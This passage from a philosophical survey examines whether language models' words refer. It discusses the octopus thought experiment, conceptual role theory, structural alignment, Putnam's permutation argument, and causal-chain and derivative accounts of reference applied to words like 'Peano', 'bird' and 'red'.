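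Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some states inside a model may nevertheless track features of the world. The *Categorical Analysis* replies that any such tracking depends on the people who wrote the text. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained models on data with two separate tokens for each thing, one for its presence in the surroundings and one for the spoken word. It measured how much a matching token from the surroundings raised the probability of the word. If a model gives the word "bird" a probability of 0.2 when a bird is present and 0.02 when a ball is, the gain is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.02), about 2.3. The trained models showed a positive gain, larger than the words' tendency to occur together would predict, and disabling some of the internal components that carried the information made their predictions worse. The *Categorical Analysis* gives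 the same reply to this experiment, because a token for a bird in the surroundings is still a representation that people supplied.

A model may track birds even though the tracking comes from other people. Someone who learned "ptarmigan" from a novel also depends on other people's encounters with the bird, and can still ask about ptarmigans. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, similarly argue that knowledge of the world doesn't require direct causal contact with it. They argue that what people already know can serve as evidence for further knowledge, just as perception can, and describe texts as "tightly tethered to the world". Their argument applies to a model only if it can have beliefs, which many critics deny.

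The argument for "bypassed" also applies to current systems with cameras and robot bodies. The *Categorical Analysis* denies that these systems are grounded, on the grounds that they process representations and lack experiential access to the world. But a robot's camera responds to the bird in front of it, so the robot already has a causal path from the bird. What it lacks must be experience, and perhaps the ability to answer for its claims. Readers who think reference requires neither can accept everything in the diagram and still hold that the model's word "bird" refers to birds.

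### Brains as predictors

A common reply to the claim that language models "merely" predict the next token is that brains learn by prediction too. The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* appeals to predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and changes its connections to reduce the errors. Evolution built brains that learn this way, and companies built models that learn by predicting tokens. The post argues that in both cases, training produces inner workings that needn't resemble the training task. Researchers at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude predicts line breaks by tracking positions along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, which is nothing like looking up which token usually follows another. Similarly, a person doing arithmetic isn't aware of predicting sensations.

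If predictive coding is roughly right, brains also learn by prediction, so being trained by prediction doesn't prevent a system from learning about the world. This also supports Millière and Buckner's warning about the redescription fallacy. But a child and a model may still be connected to birds in different ways, because the connection also depends on what corrects their predictions. When a child expects the blue jay and sees the cardinal, the cardinal causes the error signal, whereas a model's error signal comes from the token that a writer chose. If the birdwatcher, in poor light, typed "brown" for the red bird, and the model had given "red" a much higher probability, training would push the model away from the truth. Astral Codex Ten leaves the difference between tokens and sensory input for a later post.

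The model and the child are more alike when the child is listening to speech. Gomes and Shyam cite research suggesting that people predict the words they are about to hear. If so, a speaker causes the child's prediction errors too. If the father calls the butterfly a bird, a child who expected to hear "butterfly" has predicted the wrong word even though they identified the animal correctly, and they can check by looking at the windowsill.

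## The octopus thought experiment: can meaning be learned from text alone?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a learner that gets only words and can't check them against the world. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and write to each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and at first knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

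Small talk goes well, because replies similar to earlier ones are usually good enough. Then the other islander sends instructions for a catapult that throws coconuts and asks for comments. Later she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to fight it off. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, since it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and has only earlier messages to learn from. They thought a text-trained model is in the same position, however fluent it becomes.

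Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms, such as written words, and something outside language. For Bender and Koller this is chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate, which in turn concerns the world that speaker and listener share.
2. The octopus's messages and the model's training data contain only forms.
3. No one can learn a relation from one side of it. A phone book with the numbers torn off doesn't show who has which number.
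4. So neither the octopus nor the model can learn meaning.

Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, calls the octopus thought experiment essentially a variant of John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle supposed that the man's answers would fool everyone. Bender and Koller made the riskier claim that the octopus's answers would eventually fail to fool people.

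### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. They point out that many meaningful expressions have no referent. People understand the phrase "aphid-sized accordion" though no one has ever seen one, and "perpetual motion machine" though none can exist. People can also work out where a king of San Francisco would live, though there is no such king.

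"Postage stamp" has referents, but Piantadosi and Hill argue that they don't determine its meaning. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Someone who knows the word can accept these as stamps without having considered most of them before. They all play the same role. People pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

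According to *conceptual role theory*, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Physics students can think about force, mass and acceleration using the equation f = ma, though few could say what mass ultimately is. Similarly, part of the meaning of "bird" is that birds are animals, that they hatch from eggs and that nothing is both a bird and a mammal. A model trained on text can learn relations like these. To find out whether it has, researchers would have to examine how its internal states affect one another.

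Bender and Koller can answer some of these examples because their premise concerns what speakers intend, and a person who writes "justice" intends to convey something even if no object corresponds to the word. Piantadosi and Hill address intention separately. They argue that a model's sentences come from internal states that have conceptual roles, so the model means something by them in at least that thin sense. They also think large models probably plan, in a limited way, what a sentence will achieve, but in 2022 this was largely conjecture.

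They don't dismiss reference. They treat it as one part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others, and they accept that the octopus lacks another part, what coconuts look like. People who had never heard of H₂O also lacked part of the present concept of water, but the word still meant something to them. On this view, meaning comes in degrees, and the octopus has some of it.

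*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar result using the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it refers to, and its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, so someone can understand both without realising that they name one planet. According to the paper, a model's representations can have meaning if meaning includes sense, but if meaning is reference alone, they are meaningless unless they somehow acquire reference indirectly. The octopus argument therefore can't show that a text-trained model learns no meaning of any kind. It is strongest as an argument about reference, which matters a great deal for words like "bird" and "red".

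### What a pendulum leaves in a column of numbers

The premise that the data contains only forms is literally true, but people's dealings with coconuts helped cause those forms. Piantadosi and Hill observe that physicists could build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. They argue that text similarly contains clues to people's concepts because those concepts produced the text.

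Piantadosi and Hill support this with a mathematical result about recovering a system from a very limited record. Suppose someone records only the sideways position of a swinging pendulum. One reading isn't enough to tell which way the weight is moving. But plotting each reading against the one a quarter of a cycle later produces a closed loop with the same shape as a plot of position against velocity. The record of position therefore also contains information about velocity, which nobody measured. Norman Packard and colleagues showed in 1980 that similar reconstructions can work for much more complicated systems. Piantadosi and Hill regard text as such a record, a low-dimensional trace of how people use their concepts, and they claim only that a learner could plausibly recover some properties of the original system.

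An electrical circuit whose current rises and falls regularly would produce the same loop as the pendulum, so the numbers alone don't show whether they came from a weight or a current. A defender of Bender and Koller can therefore accept that text contains traces of the world and still deny that the octopus could tell what they are traces of.

Piantadosi and Hill's other example has the same limit. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, never received a zinc ion as input, yet it often correctly positions the parts of a protein that surround the ion. It has learned to leave a gap of the right shape, and chemists know from other evidence that zinc fills it.

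### Matching words to pictures without a dictionary

The claim that a relation can't be learned from one side holds for the phone book because the order of the names has nothing to do with the numbers. But the similarities among words may resemble the similarities among things, and if they do, the pattern among the words limits which things they could refer to. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has been the main defender of this reply.

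Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, first cites evidence from translation. Researchers train one set of word vectors on English text and another on German text, with no translated sentences in either. The two sets of points have similar shapes, so a program can rotate one onto the other, after which the German vector nearest to "dog" is likely to be that for "Hund". Early versions needed a few dozen known pairs, such as loan words or the numbers from 1 to 50, to find the rotation. Later versions used none. Researchers trained one network to map vectors from one language to the other and a second to distinguish the mapped vectors from genuine ones, until the second no longer could. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax and inferential relations, so they must have learned something more.

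That doesn't quite follow. The two sets of vectors could match just because English and German speakers draw similar inferences about dogs, and then the program would have connected text only to more text. Experiments with pictures are more relevant. Søgaard reports that Jiaang Li and colleagues used very few matched examples to align the vectors of language models with those of vision models, which had different designs and separate training data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that grounding doesn't require explicit sensory supervision, citing findings of this kind in which a mapping from text vectors retrieved the right visual concepts.

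These results bear most directly on another case in Bender and Koller's paper. They imagined a system with a large body of text and a large collection of photographs, but no information about which words went with which pictures. They thought it could not answer a question such as what is cute in a photograph of a dog. If the text and the photographs are similar enough in structure, such a system could work out many of the pairings. However, the results relied on a few matched examples, and this system has none. The octopus has no photographs at all, so it also lacks the visual information that the vision model supplied.

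Søgaard claims evidence only for *weak* referential semantics, a connection between words and some other representation of the world, such as the vectors of a vision model. He distinguishes this from *strong* referential semantics, a connection between words and the world itself. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also points out that, strictly speaking, Bender and Koller were asking whether models understand language, while the replies based on structure concern whether models' internal states represent anything.

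### Turning the hue circle

Even if the similarities among words perfectly match the similarities among the things they refer to, they may not determine which word refers to which thing. Suppose a learner knows from usage how similar four colour words are to each other, and has a sample of each colour, but has never encountered a word together with its colour. If red, yellow, green and blue are equally spaced around a circle, the learner could preserve the similarities either by pairing each word with the right sample or by shifting every word a quarter-turn, so that "red" goes with yellow, "yellow" with green, "green" with blue and "blue" with red. The table compares these two pairings, first on the evenly spaced circle and then on an uneven one with invented gaps of 60°, 90°, 100° and 110°.

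| Pair of words | Even circle, right pairing | Even circle, turned | Uneven circle, right pairing | Uneven circle, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" and "yellow" | 90° | 90° | 60° | 90° |
| "yellow" and "green" | 90° | 90° | 90° | 100° |
| "green" and "blue" | 90° | 90° | 100° | 110° |
| "blue" and "red" | 90° | 90° | 110° | 60° |
| "red" and "green" | 180° | 180° | 150° | 170° |
| "yellow" and "blue" | 180° | 180° | 170° | 150° |

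On the even circle, the turned pairing preserves every distance, so the learner has no reason to prefer the right one. Of the 24 ways to pair four words with four colours, eight fit perfectly: four turns (counting the one that moves nothing) and their mirror images. The similarities rule out the other sixteen, but the learner still needs 3 bits of information to choose among the eight. Being told that "red" goes with red would reduce the eight to two, since "yellow" and "blue" could still be swapped.

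On the uneven circle, only the right pairing reproduces all six distances. Real colours are uneven too. The strongest yellow is much lighter than the strongest blue, and people can tell apart more shades between some hues than between others. Colour words are also connected to words outside the circle. Writers mention red with blood and blue with the sky, so a learner who shifted the colours would have to shift blood and the sky as well. Whether this is enough to single out one pairing depends on how large the differences are compared with the errors in the learner's estimates.

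The philosopher Hilary Putnam's permutation argument is harder to escape, because it changes the distances along with the words. Pair off everything in the world, so that the cardinal at the feeder has a certain coconut as its partner. Now reinterpret the language. Each name refers to the partner of what it used to refer to, and each predicate applies to the partners of the things it used to apply to. "The cardinal is red" is now about the coconut, and "red" applies to the partners of red things, of which the coconut is one. If π(x) is the partner of x, a is what a name used to refer to, and P is the set of things a predicate used to apply to, then

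π(a) is in π(P) exactly when a is in P

so every such sentence keeps its truth value. The same goes for "Orange is more similar to red than to blue". An uneven circle doesn't help, because "similar" has a new interpretation too.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If any relation may count, then any collection with enough members can have any given structure. So if we knew only the world's structure, we would know little more than how many things are in it.

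Søgaard replies that the relations in a language model aren't arbitrary. Similarity between its vectors depends on the angle between them, a measure fixed in advance. He also requires the relations in a model of the world to be ones that people can interpret. These constraints prevent anyone from choosing a convenient relation inside the model, but a match also needs a relation in the world. The reply works only if that relation is fixed independently, for instance as the similarity that people judge or that a vision model computes. The even circle is still a problem, because rotating it changes none of the angles.

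Søgaard also wants to exclude accidental matches, so he borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition that a match must directly explain why the system succeeds at what it does. He cites studies in which models performed better when their structure was closer to that of other languages or of knowledge bases. But better training could have produced both the closer match and the better performance, so the correlation is weak evidence that the match explains the performance.

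Causal paths offer another answer to the permutation argument. Red things have led people to write "red", while the things the permutation pairs them with have not, unless those were also red. Putnam objected that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. His critics replied that causes themselves fix reference, whatever anyone means by "cause". The permutation argument applies to people's words as much as to a model's, so something other than structure must connect the child's "red" to red. If that connection is causal, whether a model's "red" can refer to red depends on whether a path through text can preserve the right kind of causal connection, which Bender and Koller's premises don't settle.

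### Coconut catapults and current models

The octopus story has turned out to be a poor predictor of what language models can do. A current chatbot will explain how to build a catapult from rope and driftwood, suggest improvements to someone else's design and give sensible advice about a bear. Many current models have also learned from images, so this doesn't show what can be learned from text alone. A text-only version of GPT-4 provides better evidence. Lyre describes tests from 2023 in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues asked it to write code that would draw a unicorn. Its drawings were more creative and varied than those of the earlier GPT-3.5, which the researchers took as a sign that it had formed visual ideas from verbal descriptions. However, its training text probably included other people's drawing code, which could account for part of the result.

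The prediction may still be right about the octopus, because it had read only the messages of two people, who perhaps never mentioned bears before the emergency. A language model's corpus, by contrast, contains instructions for building catapults and accounts by survivors of bear attacks.

A defender of Bender and Koller could say that a model's good advice doesn't show that it understands words, because the advice originates with people who have handled rope, and the islander who reads it connects "rope" to rope. But then bad advice wouldn't have shown a lack of understanding either, since many fluent English speakers who know what "coconut" means couldn't design a catapult. If the octopus's predicted failure isn't evidence, the argument has to rest on its premises alone.

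Lyre puts the burden of proof on those who accept that a language model behaves as if it understands but deny that it has meaningful internal states. Researchers usually attribute such states to people and animals to explain their behaviour, so anyone who thinks a model has none should explain its behaviour some other way. Lyre doesn't treat behaviour as decisive, though, because a machine could in principle hold a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table.

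One of the octopus's failures remains. It couldn't pick the coconut out of a row of unfamiliar objects just from knowing how people use the word. This is a failure of recognition, and a reader who knows ptarmigans only from a novel would have similar trouble recognizing one.

### Søgaard's five positions and his sixth

Søgaard's 2025 paper classifies views about language models by whether models have inferential semantics, meaning a grasp of how expressions relate to one another, whether their words refer, and what makes them refer if they do. He finds five positions in the literature:

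1. Models have syntax but no semantics. He places Searle here, along with Bender and Koller, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith.
2. Models have inferential semantics but not reference. William Rapaport, Piantadosi and Hill, and Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy hold this view.
3. Models also have reference, because their internal structure corresponds to the world's. This is the view of Søgaard's own earlier work, Ellie Pavlick and Lyre.
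4. Models have inferential semantics, and their words refer because the models belong to chains of communication that lead back to things. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, and Steffen Koch defend versions of this. Søgaard adds Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, with the reservation that they may be neutral about understanding.
5. Models have inferential semantics, but only chatbots, which people's feedback has helped to shape, can also have reference. He attributes this to Patrick Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière.

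Some of these authors only loosely fit the positions assigned to them here. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role. Lyre thinks models have some social and indirect causal grounding, as well as a structure that mirrors the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion is about language models in general.

Søgaard thinks it is hard to maintain that models have only syntax. A model has to fill in the last word of "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou …", but it has too little memory to store most of its training text, so it has to guess. He argues that guessing well requires semantics. He suspects that people who say "only syntax" really mean that models lack reference.

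Søgaard argues against the view that a chatbot's words can refer but a base model's cannot. He imagines a base model already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot is identical to the base model, yet on this view its words would refer and the base model's would not, and the same difference would hold between their copies. Søgaard finds this absurd. People who think that history matters may not, since a forged banknote is still a forgery even if it is identical to a real one.

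He also thinks that explaining understanding through chains of communication is too permissive. If causal contact with text were enough, a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would understand English. Or suppose two models learn to complete "Benny slams the door", one by associating "door" with "slams" and the other by associating it with "Benny". Both have the same connection to the text, but the first seems to have understood more. These examples are weaker objections to the claim that a model's words refer, because people can refer to things they know almost nothing about.

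Søgaard's own position, the sixth, is that base models and chatbots both have inferential and referential semantics, and that both internal structure and outside causes contribute to reference. He expects chains of communication to matter more for proper names, and structure to matter more for words such as colour terms. But if hues formed a perfectly even circle, colour terms would be among the hardest words to match to their referents using structure, so whether they are a good example depends on how uneven the space of colours is.

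## The name "Peano": reference passed on from other speakers

Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician, died in 1932, so almost no one alive today could have met him. Yet a student who reads his name in a logic textbook can ask where he taught, just as someone who knows ptarmigans only from a novel can ask what they eat. If a path through text can connect the student's use of the name to Peano, perhaps it can do the same for a text-trained model's use.

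One explanation is that the student's beliefs make the connection. On this theory, a name refers to whoever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer, with some beliefs counting for more than others. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke accepts that a few names work this way, such as "Jack the Ripper", which the London police used for whoever had committed certain murders. But someone who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman can talk about him even if they couldn't say what distinguishes him from Murray Gell-Mann.

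Kripke's alternative starts with a naming, which he called a baptism. Parents name a baby and use the name with friends, who use it with others, until it reaches people who have never met the bearer. Each person who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't have that intention, and so starts a new chain.

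Words for kinds can spread in the same way. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain that a speaker can talk about zebras because her word belongs to a chain that began with zebras, perhaps before she was born. On this view, the calculations inside a neural network don't determine what its words refer to, any more than the speaker's private thoughts do.

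### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

Hilary Putnam reached a similar view with a different argument. Putnam (1973) attacked two assumptions that philosophers had usually held together: that knowing what a term means consists in being in a certain psychological state, and that a term's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. If both were true, two people in the same psychological state couldn't use a word for different things.

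Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their counterpart on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about what each called "water". But the word applied to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had been drinking and talking about. A traveller from Earth who pointed to a glass of XYZ and said "That's water" would be wrong.

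Putnam's other example comes from ordinary life. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of an elm was the same as his idea of a beech. Yet if he had pointed to an elm and said "This is a beech", he would have said something false, so his word "beech" must have applied to beeches. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which ordinary speakers rely on experts to tell the trees apart. People rely on experts in the same way when they order porcini or chanterelles but couldn't identify either in a wood.

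Externalism is the mainstream view. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now," which overstates the agreement, since some linguists and philosophers still reject externalism. If externalism is right, a speaker can refer to beeches without being able to recognise one, and a text-trained model's inability to recognise a beech doesn't by itself show that its word "beech" fails to refer.

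### Luke, the ants and a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student named Luke who has read only one sentence about Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke texts the claim to a friend at a picnic, where ants happen to be walking through the sand in lines that spell the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants have said nothing, even though a person could read the sentence in their tracks.

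Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference. His one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel, so if beliefs determined reference, his message would be about Gödel and would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that his word refers to Peano because, unlike the ants' tracks, it has a history that leads back through other people's uses to Peano himself.

Suppose a model learns from the sentence Luke read and produces "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic." Critics say the model has received only strings of symbols, which don't by themselves determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people produced those strings while talking about Peano. Luke can refer to Peano without acquaintance, true beliefs or the ability to tell him from Gödel, so a model's lack of these things doesn't show that it fails to refer to him. The remaining question is whether the model's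 use of the name continues the chain in the right way.

In an earlier version of the paper, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) asked whether the model belongs to the speech community that uses the name. The published version focuses on the causal chain instead and treats membership as one way to secure it, so a model's words could refer even if it belonged to no speech community. In both versions, the main evidence that models qualify is that their use of language looks ordinary, which Mandelkern and Linzen say isn't decisive.

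Membership may also require drawing some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Models learn relations between words best, so this condition is unlikely to exclude them. The argument also avoids the octopus's difficulty of working out from messages alone what "coconut" stands for. Luke doesn't have to work out whom "Peano" stands for, because other people have already settled it.

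Mandelkern and Linzen end with the story of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that he refers to Peano. But Harnad would doubt that anyone could learn a first language this way, and the story just assumes that Izzy does. Izzy is also a human who wants to get out and intends to talk to someone. At most, his case shows that reference doesn't require the senses. It leaves open whether reference requires intentions.

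### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't in general make it refer. He starts from the idea that an explanation answers the question "Why this rather than that?" and has to cite a difference between the two. Suppose John has paresis, a complication that only about one in ten patients with untreated syphilis gets. His untreated syphilis explains why he got paresis and José didn't, if José never had syphilis. It doesn't explain why John got paresis and another untreated patient didn't.

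The history of "water" can explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since people on Earth encountered H₂O and never XYZ. But it can't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every encounter with water, including any in which someone first named it, was also an encounter with oxygen, because the water molecule contains oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether it would help for speakers to defer to chemists, who perhaps use "water" only for pure H₂O, at least in their scientific work. He cites the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who pointed out that a chemist will accept a normal mixture of isotopes for a warm water bath but may not for an isotope-sensitive experiment. Ordinary speakers would therefore have to defer to the right chemists on the right occasions, and it is hard to see how they could do this without the beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen wanted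 to leave out. The same difficulty arises for "bird", because everyone who has encountered a bird has also encountered an animal and some feathers.

This is a real gap in the theory, but it affects people's words as much as a model's. Something must make "water" refer to H₂O, and part of it may be that people say there is oxygen *in* water and don't call the gas "water". The community fixes the reference before a newcomer learns the word, so Luke doesn't have to settle whether "Peano" stands for the man or his beard. A model may likewise need only to inherit a reference that others have fixed. Ostertag's stronger objection is therefore about what inheriting a reference requires.

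### The intention to use a name as others do

Ostertag points out that Kripke made the speaker's intention part of the chain. If Kripke was right and a model has no intentions, the chain stops at the model, however much text about Peano it has processed. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had such intentions or if reference didn't require them, but he doubts that either is true.

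Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish several things "intention" could mean here. To refer to Peano, Luke can't need to intend the name for whoever fits his beliefs, because that would be Gödel. He also can't need to think explicitly about speech communities, since small children refer to things without doing so. The most plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use the word for whatever others use it for. Luke has this intention and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it. A model may learn to represent what writers intend because this helps it predict their next words, but that isn't the same as having such intentions itself.

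If a model produces "Kim won't eat the kiwi", one might also think that only an intention could determine whether "kiwi" stands for the fruit or the bird. Mandelkern and Linzen respond by citing findings that in BERT, an older language model, the vectors of an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses. The surrounding sentences usually determine the sense too.

A name's reference can change even when the name passes along an unbroken chain of speakers who each intend to use it as the previous one did. In 1973, the philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard from sailors and took it to name the island. He presumably meant to use it as they did, and those who learned it from him presumably meant to do the same, but today it refers to the island. Kripke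 later suggested that speakers' present intention to talk about the island overrides the older chain. Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers associate with it.

These repairs affect models differently. If present intentions can override a chain, we again have to ask whether models have intentions. Evans's proposal makes it easier for a model's word "Madagascar" to refer to the island, because most of what the training text says about Madagascar comes from the island, whatever the model intends. But the proposal has to count the information held by a whole community. Luke's only information about "Peano" comes from something Gödel did, so counting that alone would make his word refer to Gödel.

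### Baggio and Murphy's internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think the whole approach starts from a wrong assumption. On their internalist view, a word is something like an instruction to the brain's systems for thinking and planning. People refer by using words, which don't refer by themselves, and this requires mental structures that models lack. Luke's message and the ants' tracks give a reader's brain the same kind of data, but she treats them differently because she suspects that somebody meant something by the message.

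This explains how a reader tells the two apart, but perhaps not how they differ. If Luke's friend had mistaken his message for a software fault, Luke would still have said something false about Peano.

Baggio and Murphy also argue that externalism covers only a narrow class of words. The histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts, not to objects that anyone could have pointed at. "Here" refers to the speaker's location, and it is unclear what location a language model has. Even where externalism seems to fit, a model processes tokens, which needn't be words with histories of their own. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness".

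Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to fact-check what models produce. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography stood for no one, the claim that Peano taught in Bologna couldn't be false, and fact-checking would make no sense. They therefore suggest that a model's output can be *about* Peano without referring to him, because it has the subject matter it would have had if a person had written it. This makes sense of fact-checking, but it seems to include too much, since the ants' tracks would also have been about Peano if a person had made them. To exclude the tracks, Baggio and Murphy would have to add a condition about where the output came from, most obviously its history.

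### Photocopiers and Marion Starlight

A photocopier has no intentions, yet the name on a photocopied page of a Shakespeare biography refers to Shakespeare. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) uses this example to distinguish two ways in which written words can refer. The biographer's words refer because someone with beliefs, desires and intentions wrote them. The words on the copy refer *derivatively*, because they come from the biographer's. They would still refer if the page had fallen into a broken photocopier and been copied by accident. So a language model's words might refer without the model having intentions, if it only passes on the reference of words that people wrote.

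Copying single words isn't enough to make a meaningful sentence. A program that picked words at random from its training text might by luck produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564." Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would have its usual meaning, but the sentence as a whole would mean no more than one the wind had blown into the sand. For a new sentence to be meaningful, its production must also depend on the training text making sense. Language models seem to meet this condition, since they mostly produce intelligible text and would almost certainly produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. The condition applies to this overall dependence, whatever units the machine works with, so it also answers the worry about "lessness".

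Names that a model invents are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but very probably no one had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name has no chain leading back to him. They also imagine a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Before the model drew it, there was no picture for anyone to refer to.

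A defender of derivative reference could look for human intentions elsewhere:

- *People who rate the model's answers* might supply them, but Lederman and Mahowald expect a model without such training to manage the task too.
- *Developers* might supply them, as a thermometer's makers intend its readings to stand for temperatures no one has yet thought of. Yet if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built an identical one to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words referred.
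- *Users* might intend the new name to stand for whoever fits the description. But a random process could have generated the same prompt, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- *Readers* might supply them, as Cappelen and Dever have proposed. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, but a reader can understand writing made by the wind just as easily, so it needs some way to exclude that.

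The remaining possibility is that the model itself intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. An intention to rename Robespierre would explain both the description and the answers the model would give to further questions about Marion Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should treat such cases as some evidence that models have intentions.

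The strength of this evidence depends on facts we can't learn from the conversation. The model may have selected Robespierre before writing anything, in which case there was something like a baptism. Or it may have produced one detail after another until they happened to fit only one man. In that case, "Marion Starlight" would work like "Jack the Ripper", as a name for whoever fits the description, and the other words in the description would link the name to Robespierre. Researchers could try to distinguish these possibilities by examining the model's internal states as it begins to answer.

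### From "Peano" to "bird" and "red"

"Bird" fits the externalist pattern fairly well. Generations of English speakers have used the word for robins, hens and owls, though no one formally named these animals "birds", and zoologists have worked out what they have in common. A speaker who calls a bat a bird is mistaken, as Putnam would have been if he had called a beech an elm. If a model's "Peano" can inherit its reference from the people who wrote about Peano, its "bird" should be able to inherit its reference from the people who wrote about birds.

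"Red" fits this account less well. Baggio and Murphy argue that externalism has trouble explaining adjectives in general. In their example, John and James chase each other. John's chasing is athletic but unskilful, and James's is skilful but unathletic. If the chase is a single event, it can't be both skilful and unskilful. They infer that such adjectives reflect how people think about events and don't simply pick out properties in the outside world. Colour adjectives are less flexible than "skilful", but their use also depends on what they describe, since red hair is closer to orange and red cabbage is closer to purple.

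The history of "red" leads back to surfaces, to surfaces and human eyes together, or only to experiences, depending on which view of redness is right. An externalist can accept any of these, because a speaker can refer to something without having met it, as Luke does with Peano. Which shades the word covers is a harder question, because the answer varies between languages and depends on habits of use rather than on a boundary scientists could discover.

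### Quarks, Babylon and reliance on testimony

People rely on others for much of what they talk about. Tourists and schoolchildren can discuss Nebuchadnezzar's Babylon, though nobody has seen it for more than two thousand years. No one has ever seen a quark, and most people who use the word know little more than that it is a very small part of matter. Kripke notes that a person who doesn't know what quarks are can still be sure that, if the word means anything, "quarks are called 'quarks'" is true, but doesn't know which truth it states.

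Physicists' own link to quarks is also indirect, since their evidence comes from experiments. Similarly, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbits of other planets, and Kripke suggests that one of them, Le Verrier, may have named it before anyone had seen it. These cases show that a causal path can support reference even if neither the people who first used the word nor those who later learned it have perceived the thing it refers to.

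Reliance on testimony therefore can't by itself disqualify a model. But a model trained only on text relies on testimony for every word, even "wall", whereas people learn most words with the help of their senses. Someone who has only read about Babylon has seen walls, gates and crowds, and someone who can't tell an elm from a beech has seen trees.

Externalism gives no obvious reason why this should matter. If each word can inherit its reference separately, one speaker could borrow the reference of every word, but not all speakers could do this. Kripke makes a related point about a man who decides to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk". His decision doesn't give the name a referent, because nothing else determines who Glunk is. A community would have the same problem if each speaker used "bird" only for whatever the others meant by it. The people who wrote a model's training data don't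 form such a community, since many of them have looked at birds.

If borrowing reference requires an intention to use words as other people do, a text-trained model may still face a difficulty. A person who defers to botanists about elms has some grasp of other people, and of what it is to follow someone's usage, from having lived among them. The model would have to get that grasp from text too. It is unclear whether it could, but Izzy would be in the same position. Those who accept that Izzy refers to Peano have to suppose that he got it from text.

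### Rhee's referential profiles

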